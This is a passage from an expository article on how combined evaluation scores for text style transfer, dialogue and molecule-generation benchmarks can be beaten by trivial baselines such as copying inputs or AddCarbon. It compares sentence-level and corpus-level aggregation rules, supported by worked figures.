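| STRAP | 76.0% | 41.3% | 79.3% | 47.3% |

On formality, 62 of STRAP's 150 outputs met every criterion, compared with 15 for DLSM and 11 for UNMT. Agreement between the workers was low, with Fleiss's kappa (0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) ranging from 0.13 to 0.45. STRAP's lead of 47 outputs over DLSM is too large to attribute to noisy ratings, but the difference between DLSM and UNMT could easily be noise.

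The ratings can also be used to check how often outputs had both the right style and the right meaning, regardless of fluency. If the two were independent, 17.5% of UNMT's formality outputs would have had both, but only 14.7% did. DLSM and the Shakespeare results have similar shortfalls of about 3 to 4 percentage points, or four to seven outputs out of 150, while STRAP's is close to zero. The rivals therefore had a mild tendency to satisfy one criterion at the expense of the other on the same sentence, perhaps because the sentences they changed least kept both their meaning and their old style. If the two criteria had been completely separate, as in the ideal mixture, none of UNMT's outputs would have satisfied both.

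Krishna and colleagues did not have people rate the copy-or-retrieve system, so its low J comes only from automatic metrics. However, few people would accept an unchanged sentence or a random one as a style transfer.

### How many papers used the flawed score

Of the five surveyed papers that combined the criteria into an absolute score, two did so only at corpus level, where the flaw occurs, two only for each sentence, and one did both. None of the five combined automatic metrics sentence by sentence.

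Four of the 23 papers asked people which of two outputs they preferred overall. The same trick doesn't work here, because the rater sees one output at a time from each system. But such comparisons are expensive and don't produce an absolute score that later papers can compare against.

One of the corpus-level papers, *Unpaired Sentiment-to-Sentiment Translation* (2018), ranks systems by the geometric mean of style accuracy and BLEU, with BLEU measured against the input. On Yelp reviews, its own system scored 42.4, and the two earlier systems scored 10.4 and 11.9. A rough calculation suggests that a program that copied the input half the time and otherwise retrieved a random sentence in the target style would have beaten all three, with a score of about 50. The style classifier was 89% accurate, so the program's style accuracy would be about 50%. Its BLEU would also be about 50, because half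 of its outputs would match their inputs exactly.

Overall scores became somewhat more common afterwards. Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues (2023), in *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, reviewed 89 papers and found that 29 reported an overall metric, about a third, compared with about a fifth in the 2020 survey, although the two surveys selected papers differently. In 2025, Mukherjee and colleagues adopted the geometric mean of the three criteria as their overall score. A paper that uses this formula needs to state whether it combines the criteria before or after averaging over sentences.

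### How strong the result is

The copy-or-retrieve system's lead on formality was only 0.2 points over UNMT and 0.4 over DLSM. The test set has about 2,500 sentences, according to He and colleagues, so random variation in ACC and FL alone gives UNMT's GM a standard error of roughly 0.4 points. Training adds more variation, and Ostheimer and colleagues found that 84 of the 89 papers they examined reported only a single run. It is therefore safer to say that the trivial system tied with the published ones. A tie still counts against GM, because a useful score should separate a program that never rewrites anything from the best published systems by a wide margin, and J separates them by more than 11 points.

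The result also holds with a different similarity metric. When Krishna and colleagues used BLEU for SIM, the copy-or-retrieve system scored 44.4 on formality, compared with 42.6 for DLSM and 39.7 for UNMT. (The averages printed beside the 44.4 give 46.1, which would widen the lead.) On Shakespeare, the copy-or-retrieve system again scored between the two, at 34.6, and also beat the version of STRAP that draws from the widest set of probable words, which scored 32.7.

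The main comparison has only two rival systems, but an appendix adds ten sets of published outputs from the family and relationships part of the formality dataset. Krishna and colleagues report the three averages and J for each. The geometric mean calculated from those averages is 58.4 for both the copy-or-retrieve system and the best of the ten, and the other nine range from 20 to 57.7. On J, the two strongest published systems get 22.1 and 21.7, well above the copy-or-retrieve system's 8.5.

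The remaining eight have a J between 1.3 and 7.8, so the trivial system beats them even on the joint score. Their main weakness was fluency, since the classifier accepted between 8% and 62% of their outputs. A trivial system can beat a real one on a joint score when the real system's outputs are mostly ungrammatical, because copies and random sentences still get a little credit from imperfect metrics.

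Another concern is that Krishna and colleagues both proposed J and built STRAP, the system that won on it. But STRAP's win in the main tables did not depend on J, since it also led by more than 16 points on GM. Its reported advantage of two to three times over earlier work looks larger than the GM figures suggest, mostly because J drops the cube root. On formality, the product of STRAP's averages is already 2.2 times UNMT's. Much of the lead also came from GPT-2. When Krishna and colleagues replaced it with smaller networks trained from scratch, STRAP's J fell to 23.1 on formality and 13.6 on Shakespeare, close to its rivals' scores. Other researchers can check the comparison using the rivals' outputs and evaluation script in the project's code repository, *style transfer paraphrase*, although they must first obtain access to the original dataset for the formality data.

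On the harder task of converting between Shakespeare and tweets, STRAP's lead over the copy-or-retrieve system would depend on using the joint score. The geometric means of STRAP's three versions, calculated from the published averages, are about 47, 51 and 54. Krishna and colleagues did not run the copy-or-retrieve system on this task, but its score can be estimated. Their classifier correctly labels 86.1% of genuine Shakespeare sentences and 80.7% of genuine tweets, and a copy gets 100 on SIM because SIM compares each output with the input. Even if retrieved sentences scored zero on SIM, an even mixture of copies and retrieved sentences would have a geometric mean of about 53, higher than two of STRAP's three versions.

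## Other trivial systems that outscored published ones

The copy-or-retrieve system scored well because the geometric mean combined metrics that had been averaged separately. Trivial systems have also beaten real ones for other reasons. Some benchmarks relied on a single metric that didn't detect certain failures, and at least one used several sensible metrics that, even together, didn't measure whether a system achieved the purpose of the task. A joint score solves only some of these problems.

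| Trivial output | Task | Why it scored well | Would a joint score have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unchanged input | Reversing the sentiment of a review | BLEU alone rewards copying | Yes |
| "I don't know what you mean." | Replying in an online discussion | Word-overlap metrics reward stock phrases | Only with a criterion such as interest |
| Duplicates of other outputs | Reversing the sentiment of a review | Style accuracy rose and the average BLEU hardly changed | Partly |
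| Known molecules with one carbon atom added | Generating new molecules | No metric tested whether the molecules were usefully new | No |

### One metric with a blind spot

A review often shares most of its words with a human rewrite that reverses its sentiment, especially if changing one word is enough. Pang compared published systems with copying the input unchanged on 1,000 Yelp reviews, using human rewrites as references. The unchanged reviews had a BLEU of 31.4, while the best of the listed systems had 22.5. But a classifier found the target sentiment in only 2.4% of the unchanged reviews, compared with 84.3% of that system's outputs.

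Pang suggested that either the published systems had not surpassed copying or BLEU by itself is a poor measure of style transfer. The accuracy figures favour the second explanation, because the listed systems usually changed the sentiment but this did not raise their BLEU scores.

A joint score that includes style accuracy would have been low for the unchanged reviews, because at most 2.4% of them could score above zero. Combining the separate averages also gives them a low score. The geometric mean of BLEU and accuracy, both on a scale of 0 to 100, is 8.7 for the unchanged reviews and 43.6 for the system with the highest BLEU.

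Separate averages are less effective at penalizing a program that mixes two trivial strategies. Suppose a program copies half of the reviews and answers the rest with random reviews of the target sentiment. Its accuracy would be about 50% and its BLEU about half of 31.4, which gives a geometric mean of about 28. By this rough estimate, the program would outscore five of the eleven system versions in Pang's table.

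Pang proposed scoring each sentence with a formula like the earlier one by Pang and Gimpel, preferably with thresholds learned from human preferences on each dataset. A copy that clearly keeps its old sentiment gets zero because it falls below the accuracy threshold. But many researchers kept using BLEU. *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer* (Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 23 papers on formality transfer. Nine used BLEU against human rewrites to measure overall quality, another seven combined independently computed metrics with a geometric or harmonic mean, and only Krishna and colleagues used J.

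A similar problem arose in a contest for dialogue systems. *Dialog System Technology Challenge 7* (Yoshino, Hori and colleagues, 2019) describes a task in which programs had to continue Reddit conversations about a web page, using information from the page. Seven teams submitted 26 systems. The organisers added a program that always replied "I don't know what you mean" because they knew that such replies can do surprisingly well on automatic metrics.

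The constant reply had a BLEU of 2.87% when scored against five human reference replies per conversation, higher than every submitted system (1.01% to 1.83%). It also beat all but one of the primary systems on METEOR, another metric that compares words with a reference.

The number of references explains much of the BLEU result. If any one of the five human replies is "I don't know what you mean", the constant reply gets a perfect score, even if the other four are about something else. Suppose 2% of human replies are that sentence. The constant reply then matches 2% of the time with one reference per conversation, and 9.6% of the time with five independent references (1 − 0.98⁵). A specific, informative reply is much less likely to match any of them.

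Human judges were harder to fool. Three people rated each reply in a sample of 1,000 conversations, on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Reply | Relevance | Interest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant reply | 2.60 | 2.32 | 2.46 |
| Best submitted system | 2.99 | 2.87 | 2.93 |
| Human | 3.61 | 3.49 | 3.55 |

The constant reply was moderately relevant, since a person can say "I don't know what you mean" at almost any point in a conversation. Its interest score did not differ significantly from that of replies drawn at random from the training data, which scored 2.35.

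Combining BLEU and METEOR on each reply would not have helped, because both metrics reward the same stock phrase. A joint score needs at least one criterion that the trivial output fails, and the only clear one here was the human rating of interest.

The organisers switched to BLEU with a single reference, and almost all the systems then beat the constant reply. They also reported NIST, a variant of BLEU that gives less weight to common phrases, and no trivial baseline scored close to the top systems on it. They based the final ranking only on the human ratings.

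### Several metrics averaged separately

Tikhonov, Shibaev and colleagues (2019), in *Style Transfer for Texts*, manipulated two metrics by altering the outputs of real systems. They also worked with Yelp reviews, and measured style accuracy with a classifier and preservation of meaning with BLEU against the input. Their procedure had three steps:

1. Run a style classifier on a batch of outputs.
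2. Pick out the outputs that have the wrong style.
3. Replace each one with a duplicate of another output from the batch that has the right style, choosing the duplicate with the highest BLEU against the input in question.

Style accuracy, as measured by the classifier, rose to 100%, even though many inputs now had an answer written for a different review. BLEU changed by no more than it did between training runs. When Tikhonov and colleagues retrained the same architecture from scratch, BLEU could change by up to 8 points and accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. A reader who looked only at the two averages would have seen a clear gain in accuracy and no clear loss of meaning.

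A joint score would limit the gain from this trick but not remove it. The replaced outputs would score zero because they had the wrong style, while each duplicate would score its measured similarity to the input. If the trick raises accuracy from 80% to 100% and the duplicates have an average similarity of 0.1, the joint score rises by only 0.02. If the score also required a minimum similarity that the duplicates don't reach, it would not rise at all.

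But the small change in BLEU suggests that the duplicates may have shared many words with their new inputs. In that case, a joint score that used BLEU would also give them substantial credit.

Tikhonov and colleagues recommended retraining each system several times, reporting the error margins, and adding BLEU against human rewrites. Error margins help readers judge small differences. BLEU is less reassuring because, as the paper acknowledges, the duplicates raised that score too. Pang's unchanged reviews also beat every listed system on BLEU against human rewrites.

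#### The combined score on MultiWOZ

MultiWOZ is a dataset of about 10,400 conversations in which people look for hotels, restaurants, trains and other services. Its users commonly rank dialogue systems by a single number, which *DARD* (2024) defines as

Combined = (Inform + Success) / 2 + BLEU

Inform is the percentage of conversations in which the system offers a suitable venue. Success is the percentage in which it does this and also gives the details the user asked for, which makes Success a joint score. BLEU compares the system's replies with the human replies in the dataset.

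The formula only adds scores with fixed weights, so the order of averaging doesn't affect the result, but good results on one part can make up for bad results on another. Suppose one system has an Inform of 95, a Success of 95 and a BLEU of 5, while another has 85, 75 and 19. The first gets 100 and the second 99, although the first system's replies hardly resemble what a person would write.

Real systems have moved in this direction. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019) introduced a way to train systems directly on Success. *DORA* (2021) explicitly aims to raise Inform and Success rather than BLEU, on the grounds that the human replies may not be the best way to reach the user's goal.

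*Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success* (2021) re-evaluated 13 systems under conditions as equal as possible. It found inconsistencies in how researchers had preprocessed the data and reported all three metrics, and it criticised the benchmark's metrics as insufficient or under-specified.

These systems were not trivial, but a trivial program might also do well. Researchers usually replace names, addresses and similar details with placeholders before scoring, as *KRLS* (2022) describes. A program could therefore pass Inform and Success in many conversations by printing every placeholder in every reply, without writing a readable sentence.

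Requiring a minimum BLEU for each reply would be a poor remedy. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2022) report in *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* that one leading system had an average BLEU of 19.47, yet 4,686 of its 7,372 replies scored below 1. They blame the test, which fixes the user's side of each conversation in advance. A system that asks about the area of town may therefore be compared with a person who asked about the price. Both questions can be sensible, but they share few words.

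Cheng and colleagues replaced the fixed script with a simulated user that responds to what the system says. After they trained the system and the simulated user together, Inform and Success reached nearly 98%. They also scored each reply's fluency and the conversation's coherence, and found that training for Success might make the replies worse.

The benchmark's maintainers adopted a standardised evaluation script that Nekvinda and Dušek had released in 2021, which makes results easier to compare. But researchers kept the combined score, and *DARD* still used it in 2024, alongside measures of how varied the replies are.

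### A full set of metrics that misses the purpose

Chemists use generative models to propose new molecules that might become drugs. In *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization* (2019), Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues tested a program called AddCarbon on GuacaMol, a widely used benchmark for such models. AddCarbon takes a molecule from the training data, written as a string of characters, and inserts a "C", for carbon, at a random position. If the result is a valid molecule that is not in the training data, the program returns it.

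*SmileyLlama* defines the five metrics that GuacaMol uses to test whether a model has learned to produce realistic molecules. Validity is the share of outputs that chemistry software can read as molecules. Uniqueness is the share that are not duplicates, and novelty is the share of valid, unique molecules that are absent from the training data. The other two metrics compare the whole set of outputs with the training molecules. KL divergence measures how far the two sets differ in their distributions of chemical properties, and the Fréchet ChemNet distance (FCD) measures how far they differ in a neural network's representations of them. GuacaMol converts both into scores for which higher is better.

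*An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the work by Renz and colleagues, includes a table comparing AddCarbon's results with those of two neural networks (an LSTM and a VAE) and of molecules drawn at random from the training data.

| Metric | AddCarbon | LSTM | VAE | Random training molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 1.000 | 0.959 | 0.870 | 1.000 |
| Uniqueness | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
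| Novelty | 1.000 | 0.912 | 0.974 | 0.000 |
| KL score | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.982 | 0.998 |
| FCD score | 0.871 | 0.913 | 0.863 | 0.929 |

AddCarbon beat every generative model in the comparison except the LSTM on FCD. It would rank first on the geometric mean of all five scores, with 0.97 to the LSTM's 0.95. The figures for the other systems match those in *Molecular generation by Fast Assembly of (Deep)SMILES fragments*.

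*GuacaMol* (2018) had already included random training molecules as a baseline, and they score zero on novelty. But novelty only checks for exact matches, so adding one atom to each molecule makes the score perfect. The other four scores barely drop, because the altered molecules still closely resemble the originals.

A joint score makes AddCarbon look even better. KL divergence and FCD describe a whole set of molecules, so they can't be scored for each molecule, but validity, uniqueness and novelty can be combined. At least 99.9% of AddCarbon's outputs meet all three criteria, compared with about 87% of the LSTM's (0.959 × 1.000 × 0.912). None of the three measures whether a molecule is useful or different enough to count as a discovery.

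Renz and colleagues recommended measuring the probability a model assigns to real molecules that were not in its training data. AddCarbon would do very badly, since it can never produce most of those molecules. But the measure works only for models that assign probabilities to molecules.

The same work found that serious systems can also score highly without serving their purpose. Three optimisers searched for molecules that a classifier predicted would act on a chosen protein. Renz and colleagues checked the results with two more classifiers, one trained on the same data with a different random seed and one trained on separate data. The score that guided the search rose faster than the scores from both of these classifiers, and the score from the one trained on separate data sometimes fell. Many of the highest-scoring molecules contained unstable or very unusual structures that a medicinal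 chemist would reject.

Simple methods are not always degenerate, though. *Genetic algorithms are strong baselines for molecule generation* (Tripp and Hernández-Lobato, 2023) found that genetic algorithms, which repeatedly make random changes to known molecules, outperformed many complicated machine learning methods. Unlike AddCarbon, a genetic algorithm keeps the changes that improve the desired property, so it does attempt the task. The paper proposed that reviewers require new methods to have some clear advantage over genetic algorithms.

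Researchers have since given the basic metrics a smaller role. Özcelik and Grisoni (2025), in *How Evaluation Choices Distort the Outcome of Generative Drug Discovery*, analysed about a billion generated molecules and found that uniqueness and similarity to the training data can both distort comparisons. *From In Silico to In Vitro* (2025) uses validity, uniqueness and novelty as only the first of three layers of evaluation. AddCarbon would probably also pass the second layer, which measures resemblance to the training molecules. *Controllable Molecular Generative Foundation Models* (2026) cites the AddCarbon result and uses novelty and uniqueness mainly to detect memorised or repeated molecules.

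*Zatom-2* (2026) redefines novelty as one minus the average similarity between each valid output and its most similar training molecule. Adding a carbon atom usually leaves most of a molecule's structure intact, so AddCarbon should score low on this measure. But the new score is still an average, reported separately from the test of whether the molecules are physically plausible. A generator could get moderate scores on both by mixing near copies that pass that test with strange molecules that fail it, without producing any molecule that is both new and plausible.

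## Scores that combine the criteria on each output

A joint score combines the separate scores of one output into a single number. Researchers have done this with pass-or-fail rules, products, geometric means and formulas fitted to human preferences. An unchanged copy of the input scores zero under some of these rules and more than a third of the maximum under others.

### Counting the outputs that pass every test

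Li, Jia and colleagues (2018), in *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, paid workers to rate rewritten reviews and image captions from 1 to 5 on grammar, on preservation of content and on match with the target attribute, such as positive sentiment. An output succeeds only if it gets a 4 or 5 on all three. The results for Yelp reviews, based on 400 examples, include these:

| System | Grammar | Content | Attribute | Success rate |
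|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleEmbedding | 3.5 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 9% |
| MultiDecoder | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 8% |
| RetrieveOnly | 4.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 25% |
| TemplateBased | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 21% |
| DeleteOnly | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 24% |
| DeleteAndRetrieve | 3.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 29% |
| Human | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 75% |

DeleteOnly does no better than TemplateBased on any of the three averages, yet it succeeds more often. No formula that rewards higher averages could produce that ranking. DeleteOnly succeeds on only 12 more outputs out of 400, so the difference may be due to chance. Similarly, RetrieveOnly returns an existing review with the target sentiment, while DeleteAndRetrieve replaces the words that carry the sentiment, and RetrieveOnly has a slightly higher mean rating (3.70 against 3.67) but a lower success rate.

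Even the human rewrites succeeded only 75% of the time on Yelp, 56% on captions and 44% on Amazon reviews. DeleteAndRetrieve succeeded on 29% of outputs for both Yelp and Amazon, which is about two fifths of the human rate on Yelp and two thirds on Amazon. Li and colleagues found that workers judged each output largely relative to the others in the same batch, so a rating of 4 on one dataset is not equivalent to a 4 on another.

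Later papers kept the cut-off of 4 but did not always apply it to a single person's ratings. *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer with Deep Generative Models* (2023) has two raters score each output and averages their scores for each criterion. If the cut-off applies to that average, an output that gets 5 for meaning from one rater and 3 from the other can pass, even though the second rater's score is below the cut-off.

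Krishna, Nathani and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Controllable Style Transfer for Low-Resource Multilingual Settings*, use an all-pass rule with automatic metrics. Their main task is to make sentences more or less formal in Hindi, Bengali and other languages. For a test set of N sentences, the score is

AGG = (1/N) × the sum over all sentences x of ACC(x) × SIM(x) × LANG(x)

Each factor is 0 or 1, so AGG is the share of outputs that pass all three tests. SIM is 1 if LaBSE, a similarity model, rates the output's similarity to the input above 0.75. LANG is 1 if the output is in the same language as the input. The language test is necessary because LaBSE compares meaning across languages and tends not to penalize accidental translations. AGG leaves out fluency, partly because there were no suitable tools for Indian languages, so an ungrammatical output can still pass.

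ACC comes in two versions. In the absolute version, an output passes if the classifier gives the target style a score above 0.5. In the relative version, it passes if its target-style score is higher than the input's. An exact copy of the input always fails the relative version because the two scores are equal.

The all-pass rule lowered the score of one real system, the earlier Universal Rewriter, which returned 45.4% of its Hindi inputs unchanged. Of its outputs, 45.8% passed the relative style test, 84.8% passed the similarity test and 98.0% passed the language test. Multiplying these rates gives 38.1%, but only 30.4% of the outputs passed all three tests, because the copies kept the meaning but failed on style. For the best of the new systems, which copied only 4.4% of its inputs, both figures are about 78%.

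In *Exploring Methods for Cross-lingual Text Style Transfer*, Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2023) define a similar score for systems that remove toxic language, with fluency in place of the language test. When they replaced the underlying metrics for Russian, the score's rank correlation with human judgments rose from 0.106 to 0.482.

### Products, minimums and geometric means

A pass-or-fail rule gives a barely acceptable rewrite and an excellent one the same score. Multiplying graded scores preserves the difference. The J score in the 2020 experiment preserves it only for similarity, because its style and fluency scores are pass or fail.

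Wang (2026), in *AMEND*, multiplies three factors to score each output of a system that removes toxic language from English sentences. The style factor is 1 if the output contains no word from a list of toxic terms, and 0 otherwise. The other two are the output's word overlap with a human rewrite and a rule-based fluency score. Wang reports the mean of the per-sentence products "rather than a product of aggregate corpus means". For the final system the two are nearly equal, 0.660 and 0.656.

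Another option is to give each output the lowest of its criterion scores. For scores between 0 and 1, this minimum is at least the product and at most the geometric mean. Improving the other criteria doesn't raise the minimum, so an output scoring 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 gets the same result as one scoring 0.8, 1 and 1.

The next table applies these rules to three outputs, with each output's scores in the order ACC, SIM, FL. The pass-or-fail row uses cut-offs of 0.5 for style and fluency and 0.75 for similarity. Li and colleagues' rule gives the same results if scores of 0 and 1 correspond to ratings of 1 and 5.

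| Rule | Faithful rewrite (0.9, 0.8, 0.9) | Copy (0.05, 1, 1) | Random sentence in the target style (1, 0.1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| J from 2020 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Pass or fail | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Taking the cube root of the product raises low scores much more than high ones. It raises the faithful rewrite from 0.65 to 0.87 and the copy from 0.05 to 0.37, so the copy regains much of the credit the product had removed.

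A trivial system can outscore a real one even when the score combines the criteria on each output. Suppose a copy-or-retrieve system produces equal numbers of the copies and random sentences in the table. Its average geometric mean is 0.42. A real system that produces the faithful rewrite 45% of the time and scores zero otherwise gets 0.39. If the score is the product instead of the geometric mean, the trivial system gets 0.08 and the real one 0.29. Sentence-level aggregation therefore works only if an output that fails one criterion loses nearly all of its credit.

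A low score on one criterion lowers the geometric mean less as researchers add criteria. An output that scores 0.05 on one criterion and 1 on nine others has a geometric mean of 0.74. The product penalizes small shortfalls too heavily, so an output that scores 0.9 on all ten criteria gets only 0.35.

Taking the product or the minimum of an output's scores is equivalent to averaging its pass-or-fail results over every possible cut-off. If a cut-off is picked at random between 0 and 1, an output with a score of 0.8 passes 80% of the time. If each criterion has its own random cut-off, the chance of passing all of them is the product of the output's scores, and if all the criteria share one, the chance is the minimum score. A copy or a random sentence still gets some credit under both rules because the average includes very lenient cut-offs, which it can pass.

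#### Combining scores for groups of sentences

A researcher can also combine the criteria over groups of sentences within the test set. Thillainathan and colleagues train their system on scores for single rewrites, but for the reported joint score they take the geometric mean of style and meaning for each pair of a source author and a target author, then average over the pairs. The test set has 100 pairs, with 16 sentences per pair. GPT-5.1 averages 0.08 for style and 0.81 for meaning. The geometric mean of those two averages is 0.25, but the reported joint score is 0.20.

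This procedure stops a good style score on one pair from making up for a poor meaning score on another, but this can still happen between outputs within a pair. Suppose a program copies eight of the 16 sentences and replaces the other eight with sentences by the target author. The copies would get 1 for meaning and 0 for style, because the style metric measures movement toward the target author's style. If the replacements got 0 for meaning, every output would have a geometric mean of zero. The program would still beat the best reported joint score, 0.34, if the replacements averaged more than about 0.46 for style. The trained systems average at most 0.18 for style, so it is unclear whether single sentences by the target author would score that high.

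### Choosing a cut-off

Krishna, Nathani and colleagues noticed that sentence pairs with a LaBSE score below 0.6 were almost never paraphrases, and set their cut-off at 0.75. They then checked three possible cut-offs against pairs that people had judged to have the same or nearly the same meaning. The table gives the percentage of those pairs that pass each cut-off.

| Language | Cut-off 0.65 | Cut-off 0.75 | Cut-off 0.85 |
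|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 97.4 | 83.9 | 75.1 |
| Bengali | 96.1 | 76.1 | 62.7 |
| Kannada | 94.6 | 68.4 | 50.5 |
| Telugu | 90.6 | 62.6 | 45.5 |

At a cut-off of 0.75, the test wrongly rejects about 16% of the acceptable Hindi pairs and 37% of the acceptable Telugu pairs. The same cut-off is therefore stricter in Telugu, so a lower Telugu score does not show that a system is worse at Telugu. At 0.65, the test would accept most of these pairs, but also more bad rewrites.

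The ranking of systems was mostly the same at all three similarity cut-offs, but changing the style test affected it more. One version of the Universal Rewriter had extra training in translating Indian languages, and another also translated each input into English and back. In Kannada, the first scored higher under the relative test (61.3 to 59.2), but the second scored higher under the absolute test (21.0 to 17.8). The two also switched order between the tests in Telugu. The best system overall came first under both tests in both languages.

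A small change in the cut-off can reverse a ranking when many outputs score close to it. Suppose all of one system's rewrites have a similarity of 0.74, while another system gets 0.99 on half of its rewrites and 0.1 on the rest, and all the outputs pass the other tests. With a cut-off of 0.75, the second system wins by 50% to 0%. With a cut-off of 0.70, the first wins by 100% to 50%. Reporting the pass rate at several cut-offs would reveal this.

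#### Learning the thresholds from human preferences

Pang and Gimpel used 300 pairs of rewrites to learn their thresholds. A penalty applied whenever the rewrite that annotators preferred did not score at least one point higher than the other, and the training procedure adjusted the thresholds to reduce it. With A for style accuracy and B for similarity, both on a scale of 0 to 100, and C for perplexity, the full formula is

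G = ([A − 63]₊ × [B − 71]₊ × min([97 − C]₊, [C + 37]₊))^(1/3)

where [z]₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. At the ideal perplexity of 30, the highest possible score is 41.6. The faithful rewrite from the earlier table would get 25.3, and the copy and the random sentence would both get 0.

Unlike a pass-or-fail rule, this formula distinguishes good outputs from better ones. But the score rises very steeply just above a threshold. If the rewrite's similarity rises from 71 to 72, its score jumps from 0 to 12.2, while a rise from 80 to 81 adds only 0.9. Any output below a threshold scores zero, so the formula cannot rank failed rewrites.

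Pang later suggested giving each criterion its own exponent, or replacing the formula with a very small neural network if there are enough human judgments. Researchers could then choose the version whose scores match human judgments most often. Either change would add parameters to learn, so it would require more comparisons.

#### Using cut-offs only on some criteria

To choose among several candidate rewrites, *AMEND* first rejects any with a meaning score below 0.72 or a fluency score below 0.70. It then ranks the rest by a weighted sum, with weights of 0.55 for non-toxicity, 0.30 for meaning and 0.15 for fluency. Wang introduced the cut-offs because a weighted sum alone can reward a harmless sentence on a different topic. If ACC is used as the non-toxicity score, the random sentence in the earlier example would have a weighted sum of 0.73, not far below the faithful rewrite's 0.87, but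 the meaning cut-off would reject it.

The copy passes both cut-offs and scores 0.48 because there is no minimum for non-toxicity. This does little harm when the program only has to pick the best of several candidates, since any decent rewrite will beat the copy. But if the same rule were used to score whole systems, a program that only copies its input would get nearly half marks.

Wang tuned the system's control thresholds on 30 sentences and tested it on 100 others. Separating the two sets makes it harder to pick, even by accident, settings that favour one's own system on the test data.

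### Seeing which criterion failed

A joint score does not show why a system did badly. StyleEmbedding and MultiDecoder had almost the same success rate on Yelp, 9% and 8%. According to Li and colleagues, StyleEmbedding nearly always paraphrased the input without changing its sentiment, while MultiDecoder tended to lose the content. Improving the two systems would require quite different changes.

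The remedy is to report the separate averages beside the joint score, as Li and colleagues did. StyleEmbedding's average of 2.1 for attribute match, for example, shows that it failed on that criterion. Reporting the averages does no harm here because the joint score still determines the ranking and the averages only help explain it.

With pass-or-fail criteria, a paper could also report how many outputs had each combination of passes and failures. Three criteria have only eight combinations. A reader could calculate every average, every correlation and the joint score from those eight counts.

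### Trade-off curves

Some researchers plot the criteria against each other instead of combining them into one score. *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* recommends comparing systems at specific points on such plots. Its plots cover one system trained with five different values of a training setting, another trained with three, and DeleteAndRetrieve run with different values of a threshold that controls which style words it removes, which does not require retraining. Each value gives one point on the plot. If one system preserves content better than another at every level of style change, it wins on those two criteria, and no weights are needed.

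Pang and Gimpel used a simpler version of this idea, comparing systems at nearly the same style accuracy. Their full system, at an accuracy of 0.818, did better than the older system on both remaining metrics, with a similarity of 0.805 versus 0.719 and a perplexity of 29.0 versus 37.3.

On a plot of ACC against SIM, the line of copy-or-retrieve mixtures lies well below UNMT on both the Shakespeare and formality data. On Shakespeare, a mixture with UNMT's ACC of 70.5 would have a SIM of about 18, compared with UNMT's 37.5. Krishna, Nathani and colleagues include an idealised version of this line in their own plot to show how far each system is from a trivial one.

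The plot is less helpful if the similarity metric gives unrelated sentences high scores. If unrelated sentences scored 0.65, as in the earlier estimate for Yelp, a copy-or-retrieve system with an accuracy of 0.818 would have an average similarity of 0.71, almost the same as the older system's.

Trade-off curves also have limits when the systems are not trivial. Curves can cross, leaving no overall winner, and a plot with two axes leaves out fluency. Each point still consists of separate averages, so two systems at the same point can differ in how many good outputs they produce.

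### Asking people to compare outputs

People can judge several criteria at once if instructed to. In *Structured Content Preservation for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2018), annotators saw two rewrites of a review in random order and had to say which one reverses the sentiment "and at the same time preserves the content", or that the two were the same. Each comparison of two systems used 100 reviews.

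In other studies, annotators judged each criterion separately. Pang and Gimpel's annotators chose the better output for style, meaning and fluency. *Transforming Delete, Retrieve, Generate Approach for Controlled Text Style Transfer* (2019) used similar questions, added one about overall success, and let annotators choose neither output.

Asking workers about each criterion separately brings back the original problem. Against a mediocre system, the copy-or-retrieve system's copies would win many votes on meaning, its retrieved sentences would win on style, and both would win on fluency. On two datasets, *Transforming Delete, Retrieve, Generate Approach for Controlled Text Style Transfer* asked only about content and fluency, because workers would have found the target styles hard to judge. A program that only copies its input would do well on both questions.

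A joint question works well if at least one of the two outputs is acceptable. When both are bad, annotators have to pick the failure they dislike less, and some may prefer a fluent copy to a garbled rewrite. Both outputs would often be bad in a comparison with UNMT, since only 7.3% of its formality outputs met every criterion in the 2020 human evaluation. Annotators would need to choose "same" or "neither" consistently in these cases to keep the trivial system from winning votes.

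### Paired comparisons and ranks

In *Better than Average*, Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues (2021) object to averages because averages don't show which system did better on each item. Suppose one system scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on five sentences, and another scores 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1. Both average 3, but the second is better on four of the five.

They recommend the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength, λ. The probability that system A beats system B on an item is λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B). With only two systems, the strengths are the numbers of items each one wins, so the second system in the example beats the first by 4 to 1. With more systems, a program finds the strengths that best fit all the comparisons.

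Peyrard and colleagues re-evaluated 296 sets of results from summarization, translation, image captioning and dialogue. In about 30% of them, which systems came out best depended on whether they used the mean, the median or the Bradley–Terry model. They argue that the mean could be right and Bradley–Terry wrong only if the better system lost on most items, which they consider implausible. However, how badly a system fails can matter more than how often it wins, so a user may reasonably prefer a system that is slightly worse on most sentences but never produces nonsense.

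The Bradley–Terry model compares systems on one metric at a time, so researchers still have to combine the criteria first. Using J for this would help UNMT less than one might expect. If style and fluency are independent, about 41% of UNMT's formality outputs pass both tests, and about 53% of the copy-or-retrieve system's do. Most of the copy-or-retrieve outputs that pass are unrelated sentences with a similarity of around 0.11, but in a paired comparison they beat an output that failed a test and scored 0, just as a sentence with a similarity of 0.9 would.

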